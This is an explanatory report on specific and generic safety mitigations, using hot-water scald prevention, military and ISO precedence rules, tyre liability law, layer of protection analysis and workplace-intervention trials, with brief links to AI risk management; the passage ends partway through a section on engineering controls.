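# Specific and generic risk mitigations in safety engineering and AI risk management

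## What makes a safeguard specific or generic

In safety engineering, a mitigation, or safeguard, is a way to make a dangerous thing less dangerous. A specific mitigation acts on one identified way in which harm could come about. For example, a relief valve opens before a boiler bursts, and a technician can test on a bench whether it opens at the right pressure. A generic mitigation is a general commitment, such as to stay vigilant, train the staff or keep the matter under review. The two can look alike on paper, since both are listed under "mitigation", and the difference matters most when someone has to decide whether a product is fit for release. Companies that build AI models face that decision too, and their safety policies contain both kinds of mitigation.

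### Hazards, paths and what remains

The basic terms have standard definitions in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two international standards bodies for people who write product standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the protective measures are in place. (Usage does vary. The British product safety regulator wrote OPSS's *Risk Lexicon* because several definitions of "risk", "hazard" and "harm" were in circulation.)

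A hazard harms someone only through a sequence of events, called a failure path. Hot tap water is one example of a hazard. Homes usually store it at around 60°C, which causes a second-degree burn on an adult's skin in three seconds and a third-degree burn in five. Children burn faster. *Randomised controlled trial of thermostatic mixer valves* (Kendrick, Stewart and colleagues, 2008), the plan for a trial in Glasgow social housing, describes at least three failure paths that lead to bath scalds in small children. Most often the child falls or climbs into the water unsupervised. Less often, the child or a sibling turns on the hot tap, or a parent or sibling puts the child into a bath that is too hot.

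ISO/IEC uses the term "risk reduction measure" for any action or means that eliminates a hazard or reduces a risk, with examples ranging from inherently safe design to training and supervision. Within this broad category, a mitigation is specific if its description identifies the failure path it acts on and explains how it acts, and if it can pass or fail a test. A generic mitigation is not aimed at any particular failure path.

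### A valve, a label and a promise

A household with a two-year-old might consider three measures against scalds: a valve that caps the temperature of the bath tap, a warning label beside the tap, and a promise to be careful. For each measure, the household can ask which path to a scald it acts on, how it works, and what result would show that it fails.

The valve, called a thermostatic mixing valve, joins the hot and cold pipes that feed the tap. *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital* (Hartley, McCarthy and Greenwood, 2011) describes how one common model works. Hot and cold water meet in a mixing chamber and flow past a thermostat. If the mixture is too hot, the thermostat pushes out a pin that moves the valve towards the hot inlet, so less hot water gets in. If the cold supply fails altogether, the hot inlet closes. The Glasgow plumbers were to set their valves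 at 44°C, plus or minus two degrees, which keeps the bath tap at or below 46°C, the maximum that the Child Accident Prevention Trust recommends.

All three of the Glasgow paths need very hot water to come out of the bath tap, so the valve acts on all of them. It gives an adult who hears a child crying time to help, because even at 49°C, a little above the valve's limit, a second-degree burn takes about nine minutes. A simple test can also reveal a failed valve before anyone is hurt. Someone runs the tap for a minute and puts a thermometer in the water, and a reading above 46°C means the valve has failed.

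The label might read "Caution: very hot water". It addresses the path in which an adult runs the bath too hot, and it works only if the adult reads it. Laughery and Wogalter, in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, explain that people may not see a warning, may not understand it, or may understand it and carry on regardless. The label has no mechanism for protecting a toddler who climbs in while the adult is in the next room. One could test the label by putting it up in fifty bathrooms and counting how many adults check the water. It is therefore a specific, though probably weak, mitigation against one path, and it does nothing about the others.

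A parent's promise to be careful doesn't specify how the child might be hurt, and its mechanism is whatever kind of attention the moment requires. The main problem is that it is hard to say what would count as the promise failing. If the child gets scalded, people will naturally conclude that the parent wasn't careful enough. That conclusion doesn't count against the promise itself, so the parent can make the same promise again.

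Rewording a generic promise can make it specific. A tired parent may still break the promise "I will not leave the bathroom while the hot tap is running", but it identifies how a child could be scalded, and a visitor could notice if the parent broke it. ISO/IEC similarly advise writers of standards to replace the word "safe" with the objective where possible. Their example is "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering", and a laboratory can measure slip.

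### Specific, strong, and there in time

People often confuse three separate questions about a measure: whether it is specific, whether it is strong, and whether it is in place before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

American water heaters show how weak a specific measure can be. In 1988 the manufacturers voluntarily agreed to set the thermostats of new heaters to 120°F (49°C) at the factory. This measure specifies the path, the mechanism and the number. More than twenty years later, in *Still too hot*, Shields, McDonald and colleagues measured the hot water in 976 Baltimore homes. Nearly all the homes had heaters bought since the agreement, but the water was above 120°F in 41% of the homes.

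The mechanism is part of the explanation. A heater's thermostat controls when the heating comes on but does not fix the temperature at the tap, and the relevant American code allows the water to be up to ten degrees above or below the setting. Many dials are marked from 1 to 10, or with words such as "hot" and "hottest", instead of degrees. Residents and installers can also turn the dial up, although Shields and colleagues could not tell how many had done so. Water was at a safe temperature for 85% of electric heaters but only 55% of gas heaters, perhaps because adjusting an electric heater takes a licensed professional.

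Mixing devices have also failed. Kendrick and colleagues describe an American pilot project that installed anti-scald devices in 20 homes in 1993. The devices cooled the water, but within nine months 19 of the 20 had to be removed because sediment had built up in them.

A measure can also be specific and strong but act on the wrong path to harm. According to Shields and colleagues, hot tap water causes nearly a quarter of scald burns in the United States. A valve under the bath, however well it works, will not stop a toddler from being scalded by a mug of tea. It does not cool the kitchen tap either, because it is designed to leave the stored water hot for the rest of the home.

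Timing also matters, because a promised measure doesn't reduce the risk until it is in place. A landlord who promises to fit mixing valves at the next refurbishment has made a specific commitment to what may be a strong measure. That may be a good reason to trust the landlord, but the child in the flat still has 60°C water tonight. For a manufactured product, the corresponding deadline is release. Laughery and Wogalter want the search for hazards finished by then, and they consider recalls and retrofits a poor substitute for doing the analysis on time.

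Their best example is the car seat. Front seats in most American vehicles recline until they are nearly flat, and a passenger who lies back in a moving car loses contact with the shoulder belt, which then does little in a crash. Engineers could build a seat that stops at a safe angle. They could also fit an interlock, so that the car will not move off with the seat down and the seat will not go down with the engine running. Either would be specific and, if well made, strong. Virtually all manufacturers have chosen a warning in the owner's manual. That is specific too, and it is in place on the day of sale, yet most people in the studies that Laughery and Wogalter cite did not know of the hazard. The manufacturers do have reasons. They believe that buyers want the feature, and a drowsy driver can pull over, recline the seat and sleep. (The interlock would allow for that as well.)

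### Dangers that nobody listed

Generic measures, however, can protect against hazards that nobody has identified. ISO/IEC define "safe" as the state of being protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. Designers can only add a valve for a path to harm that someone has thought of, so even a full set of specific mitigations is only as complete as the list of hazards it was based on. A parent who stays in the bathroom doesn't need such a list. The parent may stop a child from slipping on wet enamel or an older brother from bringing in a hairdryer, and may also prevent accidents that are harder to predict.

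The same idea appears in workplace safety. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), a study for the US Congress, separates worker training from worker education. Training covers known hazards and the available means of protection, such as how to lock a machine during maintenance or clean a respirator. Education prepares workers to analyse and respond to "new circumstances and unforeseen problems". The Office considered workers with these skills indispensable. It also conceded that the effects of both training and education are difficult to measure, because many other factors affect injury rates, and that most programmes therefore counted students taught or hours of instruction. This difficulty is a persistent weakness of generic measures. They may well do good, but someone deciding about a release usually cannot find out how much.

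### Removed, blocked, watched

Sorting failure paths into three states helps show the status of each path, which a list of measures does not show on its own.

- A path is **removed** when it can no longer occur. If no hot pipe runs to a basin, nobody can scald a hand there.
- It is **blocked** when a barrier with a known failure rate stands in it, as a tested mixing valve does.
- It is **watched** when people are counting on someone to notice in time, for instance the parent who dips an elbow in the bath.

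A single home can have all three, with a cold-only basin, a valve on the bath, and a kitchen tap that is safe only if everyone uses it carefully.

People can easily mistake a watched path for a blocked one. The Royal Adelaide Hospital in South Australia had mixing valves on every tap and shower in its patient areas, which should have blocked the scald paths. But when Hartley and colleagues checked the wards with an infrared thermometer, they found 36% of the taps running above 50°C, the limit for water that reaches patients and staff, with a highest reading of 68.5°C. Some valves were faulty and others were badly set. The hospital's engineers acknowledged that they made no scheduled measurements and relied on doctors, nurses and other staff to report overly hot water. Without measurements, nobody knew how often the valves failed, so in practice these paths had only been watched.

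General alertness helped, since some staff had complained that the water seemed too hot, and their complaints added to the case for the audit. But the audit still found water above 63°C at 22 of the 28 hand-washing stations in the ward bays, which staff used frequently. The repair required three new valves and about half an hour's adjustment for each of the other valves.

Hartley and colleagues had a grim reason for looking. At another Australian institution a patient had collapsed alone in a ward shower with only the hot tap on, suffered scalds over 70% of the body, and died. No amount of care on the patient's part could have helped by then, and nobody else was there to notice. (Whether a barrier is good enough to count as one at all is a matter on which process engineers have formal tests.)

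### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety specialists mostly sort measures by type instead. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* describes the system used by NIOSH, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. It has five levels, with the preferred one at the top. The right-hand column applies each level to the hot tap.

| Level | What it does | At the hot tap |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard at its source | No hot pipe to the tap |
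| Substitution | Replaces the source of the hazard with a safer alternative | Cooler water in the tank |
| Engineering controls | Reduce or prevent contact between the hazard and people | A mixing valve |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work, to cut the duration, frequency or intensity of exposure | A label, or a rule that cold water goes in first |
| Personal protective equipment | Shields the person who wears it | Rubber gloves, which are some use at the sink and none in the bath |

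The main reason for the order is that the higher levels require less effort from people. Elimination, substitution and engineering controls work "without significant human interaction", as CDC puts it, while administrative controls and protective equipment need continual effort from workers and their supervisors. For similar reasons, ISO/IEC prescribe a shorter sequence for products: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. They argue that a safe design is likely to stay effective, whereas guards can fail, people can defeat them, and users might not follow instructions. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the further reason that employers, workers and inspectors can more easily check whether an engineering control is working.

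A safeguard from a higher level can be the worse choice if it creates another risk. Hospitals keep their stored hot water above 60°C because legionella, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, multiplies in cooler tanks. Turning the tank down, which is substitution, would replace a scalding risk with an infection risk. The mixing valve ranks one level lower, but it keeps the bath cool while the tank stays hot. CDC and ISO/IEC both tell designers to check that a fix for one risk has not created another.

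The levels of the ranking also differ in how specific a safeguard must be. The top three largely force a designer to be specific, since nobody can build a guard against a contact they have not identified. Administrative controls can be specific ("run the cold water first") or generic ("bathe with care"). *The Administrative Hierarchy of Controls*, an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, ranks these controls by the effort each demands, with warnings at the top, followed by forms and checklists, work practices, written procedures and, at the bottom, training. Among warnings, an alarm that sounds only when the danger is present works better than a permanent sign, because workers stop noticing the sign. According to the article, a well-designed administrative control often works better than a poorly designed engineering one. The Baltimore thermostats seem to be an example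 of such a poor engineering control.

Choosing a safeguard from one level does not rule out using the others. Laughery and Wogalter give the example of a power station, where a warning sign on the fence is still useful.

The hierarchy began as a rule for designers. According to ThinkReliability, a company that blogs about accident prevention, the US National Safety Council was promoting an early version by the 1950s that urged companies to try design changes first and to use barriers, guards and protective equipment where no design change was feasible. According to Occupational Health & Safety, an earlier hierarchy put engineering first, and elimination and substitution were later added above it. One American standard now ranks avoiding a hazard from the start above eliminating it later.

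The order is easy to defend as advice to someone designing a process from scratch. CDC points out that elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options at that stage, and the most difficult once a process is running. But people also read the hierarchy as a factual claim that measures from the upper levels prevent more injuries than measures from the lower ones. CDC calls the order one of "general effectiveness", and ISO/IEC appeal to what "experience has shown". These are claims about how often measures work, which trials and injury records can support or contradict.

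## Engineering rules for deciding whether a safeguard counts

Engineers who approve designs can seldom test every safeguard, so they rely on written rules. Some rules set the order in which designers should try different types of measure. Others determine whether a safeguard deserves credit, and how much. The rules come from standards bodies, the US military, the courts and the chemical industry, and they are largely consistent on training, warnings and promises of care.

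### Orders of precedence

For products, ISO/IEC prescribe safe design first, then guards, then information for users. This order rests on the assumption that a protective property inherent in the product will probably last as long as the product does. A toy that runs on a three-volt battery still cannot electrocute anyone after ten owners, whereas the guard on a circular saw can be removed. ISO/IEC give no data to support the assumption.

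The rule also allows a designer to move down a step to guards only when safe design cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough. Information for users never replaces a safe design or a guard that the designer could have provided. ISO/IEC also tell designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour.

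Once designers have chosen a measure, they must show that it works. Where a safety standard sets performance requirements, ISO/IEC say it should list the risks, state what each control must achieve, and give a detailed method for checking. For the brakes of a mobile machine, they suggest specifying a stopping distance in metres from 20 km/h rather than describing the brakes. An inspector can measure that distance and fail a machine that exceeds it, which would be impossible with a vague requirement such as "brakes with due care".

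The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out a more detailed order. Designers first try to eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material. If they can't, they alter the design to make the accident rarer or less severe. They then turn to engineered features or devices, such as ones that interrupt the accident sequence, and after those to warning devices that detect a dangerous condition and alert people to it. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. This order separates eliminating a hazard from reducing it, which ISO/IEC combine under safe design, and it ranks alarms above signs.

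The Department grades the probability of each accident from A (frequent) to F (eliminated), where level F means that the accident cannot happen. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move an accident to level F. An accident that could kill someone remains a medium risk even if engineers judge it "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. Only level F matches what the previous section called a removed path, and at every other level the path is at best blocked.

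The Department also records planned risk reductions separately from those already achieved. For each hazard, engineers log an initial risk, a target risk and an event risk. The target risk is the level that the programme manager plans to reach. The event risk applies to the hardware and software as they stand for a particular test or deployment. A guard that the contractor will fit next year can therefore lower the target risk but not the event risk of this month's trial. A named authority must accept that event risk before anyone is exposed to it. Engineers must also verify that each chosen measure is in place and validate that it works, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.

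The order is somewhat flexible. Managers apply it within limits of cost, schedule and performance. For hazards that could kill or maim, the Department says only that they "should" avoid relying solely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

### When a warning replaces a safer design

American courts have had to decide whether a manufacturer can sell a dangerous design with a good warning when a safer design is available. Judges often consult the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law. Comment j in the second Restatement (1965) favoured the manufacturer. A seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and heed it, and a product that was safe if they did was not defective.

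The third Restatement takes the opposite view. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. Comment l adds that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", since users may miss or ignore them. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough. The law article *Remove Child Before Washing* points out that the two comments conflict.

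That conflict was central to the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded and struck him. A prominent label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned users never to combine those two sizes, to inflate the tyre only in a safety cage or on a mounting machine, and never to lean over it. Martinez ignored these warnings. But he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he believed the rim was 16 inches too. There was no evidence that his workshop had a safety cage, and a colleague testified that its mounting machine did not work.

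The label's main instruction could therefore protect only a worker who knew the size of the rim. A different tyre would have protected Martinez even if he did not know the size. His tyre failed at the bead, the loop of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim. Goodrich's bead had a splice that could break if it was the last part to slip into place. Other manufacturers used a newer type, wound by computer from a single strand, with no such splice. Goodrich's expert testified that on the wrong rim Goodrich's bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch and the newer type not until at least 130. Goodyear began using the newer type in some truck tyres in 1977. Goodrich adopted it for some of its own tyres in 1991, a year after making the tyre that injured Martinez.

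The court upheld the award of damages by five votes to four. The dissenting judges thought the warning was clear enough to make the tyre reasonably safe as a matter of law, and they noted that few reported accidents involved tyres with this label. According to Goodrich, 33 of the 34 other lawsuits over mismatched tyres concerned tyres without the pictorial warning, so the label may have prevented many explosions. But the opinion does not say how many tyres of each kind were in use, so readers cannot work out how effective the label was. The majority accepted that the accident record was relevant and might persuade many juries, but did not consider it decisive on its own.

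An American jury therefore weighs warnings as one factor among several. The alternative design must not destroy the product's usefulness or introduce dangers as great as the one it removes. Goodrich also argued that a stronger bead would create such a danger by letting a mismatched tyre survive inflation and then blow out on the road, but its witnesses could not name anyone who had been hurt that way.

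European law is about to apply a similar rule more widely. In the recitals to the new product liability directive, the Council of the EU (2024) states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer should foresee that a machine operator may lose concentration. On software, the recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Under the directive, though, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024).

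### Layer of protection analysis

A designer who follows all of these rules still does not know how many safeguards are enough. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on using a car industry standard for military systems, criticizes the Department of Defense's order for providing "little definition" of the mitigation each level of risk requires.

To decide whether a safeguard counts, the chemical industry uses layer of protection analysis, which puts rough numbers on safeguards. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, companies developed the method in the 1990s and a book set it out in 2001. Its estimates are accurate to about a factor of ten, and its rules are conservative. A team works through five steps.

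1. It picks one scenario, which pairs a cause with a consequence. "The pressure control fails and the vessel bursts" is a scenario, and "overpressure" is not.
2. It estimates how often the cause occurs. For equipment this is a failure rate. For human error it is the number of times a year that people do the task, multiplied by the chance of a mistake each time. A crew that fills a tank 100 times a year and gets it wrong once in 1,000 fills will start the scenario 0.1 times a year.
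3. It lists the safeguards and credits only those that qualify as independent protection layers. Each of these has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed.
4. It multiplies the frequency of the cause by all of the failure probabilities.
5. It compares the result with a target, and adds or improves a layer if the result is too high.

British regulators and fuel companies gave a fuller version in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which they wrote after a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield depot in 2005. In slightly simplified notation, the frequency of the accident is

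f = Σ ( fᵢ × Eᵢ × PFDᵢ₁ × PFDᵢ₂ × … × Mᵢ )

Here fᵢ is the frequency of cause i, and each PFD is the failure probability of one layer that protects against that cause. Eᵢ is the probability that the conditions required for the accident are present (a tank can overflow only while someone is filling it). Mᵢ is the probability that the release causes harm, for example because the vapour ignites while people are nearby. Σ adds the results for all the causes. A team can also run the calculation for a single cause. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) compares the two methods.

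Teams need to be careful with E. If business improves and the site fills its tanks twice as often, the old value is wrong, and the team may not think to reopen the analysis.

The target depends on how many people the accident could kill. Under the fuel storage guidance, a scenario that could kill one person is broadly acceptable if its frequency is below 1 in 100,000 a year. The threshold is 1 in a million for two to ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for 11 to 50. If the frequency is above the relevant threshold, up to 1 in 10,000 a year, the operator must show that it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

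Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose two devices each fail on 1 demand in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together on 1 demand in 10,000. If a single cause accounts for a tenth of each device's failures and disables both at once, they fail together on about 1 demand in 1,000. Even this modest overlap makes the accident about ten times as likely as it would be if the failures were unrelated. Analysts therefore put most of their effort into deciding what counts as independent.

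### What earns credit

*Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from the process safety consultancy Primatech, reports that mistakes in choosing independent protection layers are common. Lists of the tests a safeguard must pass to qualify overlap heavily but vary in length. Primatech lists a minimum of three, Purdue University's teaching slides list four, and CCPS lists seven.

A safeguard must be effective, meaning it can stop the particular accident by itself. Under the fuel storage guidance, it must be able to detect the danger, determine what to do, and do it in time. A high-level alarm on a tank does not qualify, because someone still has to decide to close a valve and then close it. Purdue calls this requirement specificity and says that engineers must have designed the safeguard to prevent the hazard in question. Whether a safeguard counts therefore depends on the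 scenario. The wall around a petrol tank may keep a spill out of the groundwater, but it does not count as a safeguard against an explosion because it will not prevent a vapour cloud from forming.

A safeguard must also be independent of the event that starts the accident and of every other layer the team has credited. In the simplest form of the method, a single shared sensor, valve or operator disqualifies the safeguard. A more detailed analysis can accept "sufficient" independence, but the team must then examine how each component might fail. Some analysts find the simple rule too conservative, but some companies use it anyway because the detailed case is hard to make.

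*Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), from the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a failure caused by safeguards that were not independent. Vapour recovery units capture the petrol vapour that escapes when tankers fill up at a depot. In the unit HSE investigated, the overfill protection depended on the same computer that ran the unit. When the computer failed, the overfill protection failed too, the inlet and outlet valves stayed open, and petrol ran through the unit and out of the air stack. The emergency shutdown and the protection against overheating also relied on that computer, so a single fault could disable all three safeguards, even though they might look like separate layers on paper. HSE told other operators to inspect their units physically and compare what they found with the drawings and risk assessments.

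A third requirement is dependability. Purdue asks each layer to cut the risk by at least a factor of ten, and claims of a larger reduction need better evidence. Under the fuel storage guidance, an automatic shutdown system can be credited with more than a factor of ten only if it complies with BS EN 61511, the British edition of the international standard for such systems. The guidance also warns against relying on manufacturers' figures, since these may come from ideal conditions and a device may perform considerably worse on a real tank.

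Finally, people must be able to audit the safeguard for as long as the site depends on it. They need to know how its performance could degrade, what to check, how often to check it, and how to confirm that the checks happen. CCPS also requires access security, which makes it hard to change or disable the safeguard without permission, and management of change, which requires a formal review before anyone modifies it.

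Several common safeguards fail these tests. Purdue tells students not to credit training or preventive maintenance as a layer. A sign or written procedure alone gets no credit because it neither detects the danger nor acts on it. The fuel storage guidance gives no credit for occasional, ad hoc tank checks. It also gives no separate credit for reminder alarms that operators set for themselves near the end of a fill, because the operator who hears the alarm already has to stop the fill.

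Training reduces risk, but its benefit is already in the calculation. A well-trained crew makes fewer of the mistakes that start a scenario, and the team can use that lower error rate in step 2 if it has evidence for it. Crediting training again as a layer would count the same benefit twice. The same is true of maintenance, because a relief valve's failure probability of 1 in 100 applies only if someone maintains the valve.

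### When a person counts as a layer

An operator's response can count as a safeguard if it passes the same tests as equipment. If the gauge on a petrol tank sticks while the level is rising, an alarm that relies on that gauge will not sound, so the operator needs a second sensor. If the accident began because a valve would not close, the response cannot rely on closing that valve. If it began because the operator forgot to stop filling the tank, the team may have to rule out the same operator's response to the alarm. Purdue's rule is to credit the operator at most once in any scenario.

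The operator also needs enough time to respond and has to know what to do. The fuel storage guidance gives the team questions to ask. Will it be obvious which tank is overflowing? Where will the operator be when the alarm sounds? Which valve needs closing, and can anyone reach it safely? Has the crew rehearsed the response?

Written instructions are part of the layer. The Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) advises that a procedure typically must be at least 95% accurate to help reduce human error, because people tend to compensate for the remaining 5%. For emergencies, it usually recommends a troubleshooting guide over a fixed sequence of steps, since nobody knows in advance what state the plant will be in.

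A safeguard that relies on a person gets little credit, even when it is well designed. HSE's *Control systems* gives 1 in 10 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on demand. The fuel storage guidance caps the credit for the operator's response at a factor of ten if the alarm runs through the plant's ordinary control system. The company must also keep showing, through emergency exercises and other observed tests, that its people can do the task, and it must keep the records.

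A team can make a case for giving operator patrols some credit if a formal procedure requires operators to check the tanks at fixed intervals during a fill and they have time set aside to do so. Checks that operators make only when they happen to be passing earn no credit. An alert worker might still smell petrol and realise that something is wrong, but the smell is unlikely to reveal which tank is leaking, and a worker who goes to find out may walk into the vapour cloud.

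### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. A control system keeps the pressure in a vessel at a safe level, and it fails 0.1 times a year. (The fuel storage guidance does not allow a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, which is about 0.09 a year.) When the control system fails, an automatic trip should shut off the supply, and if the trip does not work, a relief valve should open. The trip and the valve each fail on 1 demand in 100. A burst could kill one person, and the company's target is 1 in 100,000 a year.

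| Safeguards after the control fails | Calculation | Bursts per year | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trip and relief valve | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes, just |
| Trip shares the failed sensor; relief valve | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | No, 100 times too high |
| The same, plus "staff will stay alert" | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 1 | 1 in 1,000 | No, 100 times too high |
| The same, plus an operator who responds to an independent alarm | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | No, 10 times too high |

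In the second row, the control failed because its pressure sensor was stuck on a low reading. The trip uses the same sensor, so it does not act either. The trip may pass its annual test on a day when the sensor is working, but it gives no protection when the sensor is stuck low.

The sensor may not cause every failure of the control system. Suppose it causes three in ten, and the trip deserves full credit for the other seven. The sensor failures then contribute 0.03 × 0.01, or 0.0003 bursts a year, and the others contribute 0.07 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000007. The total is about 1 in 3,300 a year. The simple rule's estimate was therefore about three times too high, but the burst rate is still about 30 times the target, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared sensor.

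A promise that "staff will stay alert" counts as a factor of 1 in the calculation, so it does not reduce the estimated risk. The promise does not specify what staff would notice, what they would do or how often they would fail, so the team has no smaller number to use. Turning it into a defined response, with its own alarm, sensor and means of shutting off the supply, reduces the risk tenfold. Giving the trip its own sensor reduces the risk a hundredfold and meets the target.

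### A checklist before deployment

The following list synthesizes these standards, and no single one of them contains it. It is for a team that wants to record a failure path as removed before a product goes into use.

1. The team has named the path, from the first fault or error to the harm.
2. It has stated the mechanism by which the measure stops that path, including how the measure detects the danger and acts in time, if it needs to do either.
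3. The measure works even if nobody notices anything. If it does need a person, the team claims no more than a factor of ten and has tested the person's response.
4. Nothing that starts the accident can also disable the measure, and no other safeguard that the team relies on shares its sensors, power, software or operators.
5. Someone has tested the measure under realistic demand, in the version and the conditions in which people will use it.
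6. An outsider could audit it, because the team has recorded how it might degrade, who checks it, how often, and with what results.
7. Users and staff cannot easily switch it off or bypass it, and any change to it triggers a review.
8. The team has looked for new hazards that the measure brings with it, and has dealt with any that it found.

A design change that makes the path impossible satisfies several of these points at once, because nothing is left to fail on demand or be switched off. A trip or a relief valve can satisfy all eight and still fail on 1 demand in 100. The team should record that path as "blocked" and put the failure rate next to it. If the measure depends on somebody noticing in time and nobody has tested the response, the path is only "watched", and the team should tell whoever approves the release.

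Goodrich's label would have failed at the third point because it relied on a worker noticing the rim's size. The vapour recovery unit would have failed at the fourth. In both cases, a reviewer could have found the problem on the drawings before anyone was hurt or any petrol escaped.

### Scenarios that nobody listed

Layer of protection analysis covers only the scenarios that someone has put on the list. Suppose that the team in the example overlooked a cause that bursts the vessel once in 1,000 years, and that neither the trip nor the relief valve can stop it. The real frequency would then be about 100 times the calculated one, and nothing in the arithmetic would reveal the error. (People who write safety cases for AI systems have the same difficulty, since they too must start from a list of ways in which harm could happen.)

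After Buncefield, HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined a sample of studies from fuel storage sites. According to the fuel storage guidance, the studies had not identified all the causes of overflow, so they may have underestimated how often the safeguards would have to work.

A team can also list the right cause and misjudge the consequence. Before Buncefield, analysts would have expected an overflowing petrol tank to produce a flash fire or a burning pool, with perhaps one death on the site at worst. They did not recognise that petrol cascading down the side of a tank could feed a much larger cloud of vapour. About 300 tonnes overflowed, and the cloud spread up to 250 metres from the tank and exploded violently enough to wreck buildings. A team that planned for one death would have aimed for a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. For an explosion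 that could kill 11 to 50 people, the target is a hundred times stricter, at 1 in 10 million a year.

ISO/IEC caution that the absence of past incidents does not necessarily mean the risk is low. Under the fuel storage guidance, teams should search separately for equipment failures, human errors and outside events, and include the people who fill the tanks, who may not work the way the designer expected. This should produce a longer list of what could go wrong, although no team can prove that its list is complete.

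## Trials and before-and-after studies of accident prevention

ISO/IEC gave no data for ranking safe design above guards and warnings. Such data exist for accidents at work. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed them in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a Campbell systematic review, which follows a protocol fixed in advance. They concluded that engineering controls prevent more injuries than training, campaigns or inspections do. That is probably right, but the evidence is thinner and less direct than the size of the review suggests.

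### How the reviewers sorted 100 studies

The reviewers searched for studies up to July 2015 and included 100. Sixteen were randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the safety measure. Thirty were controlled before-and-after studies, which compare the change at workplaces that adopted a measure with the change at workplaces that did not. The other 54 were time series, which follow injuries over several years around the date of a change. Some studies tested more than one measure, so the review covered 120 interventions. The reviewers rated 38 interventions as high quality, 32 as moderate and 50 as low.

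They classed each intervention by what it tries to change. Some measures aim at individuals' attitudes (campaigns, lessons, group discussions), behaviour (skills training, feedback, coaching) or bodies (fitness programmes). Others aim at the group or the organisation. These include work on "safety climate", the staff's shared sense of how much safety matters relative to output, and "structural" changes, a broad class that ranges from machine guards and safer needles to laws, inspections and financial incentives. Programmes that combine several of these measures form a separate class.

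This sorting only partly matches the distinction between specific and generic measures, since a lesson on one kind of needle injury is specific and a law that requires "training" may not be. But Dyreborg and colleagues noticed that the less effective behavioural programmes often tried to prevent all injuries at once, without addressing any particular hazard.

Most results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the measure made no difference. When injuries are rare, a ratio of 0.7 means roughly 30% fewer of them. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval. If it includes 1, chance alone could explain the result.

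| Intervention and follow-up | Controlled before-and-after studies | Randomised trials | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls, up to 1 year | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) | Strong evidence of a moderate effect |
| Programmes combining individual and organisational measures, up to 1 year | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) | 0.88 (0.67–1.17) | Moderate evidence of no effect to a moderate one |
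| Leadership and safety climate, up to 1 year | Not pooled | Not pooled | Limited evidence of a small to moderate effect |
| Teaching, up to 1 year | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | None | Limited evidence of no effect |
| Group discussion and counselling, 1 to 3 years | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) | 0.52 (0.29–0.93) | Limited evidence of a strong effect |
| Fitness training, up to 1 year | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) | None | Limited evidence of no effect |
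| New laws, over 3 years | None | None | Limited evidence of a small to moderate effect, all from time series |
| Enforcement, 1 to 3 years | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) | Moderate evidence of little or no effect |

In the last column, "strong" evidence means at least three high-quality studies whose estimates point the same way. "Moderate" means two such studies, or three of medium and high quality, and "limited" means one high-quality study or two of medium quality. There can therefore be strong evidence of a small effect, and a large effect found in only one medium-quality study counts as insufficient evidence.

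### Engineering controls

The most striking number in the table, 0.28, comes from only two studies. In one, hospitals adopted a redesigned bin for used needles and other sharp instruments, and injuries from the bins fell by 82%. In the other, young and inexperienced workers got a safer knife for opening boxes, and their injuries fell by about half, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

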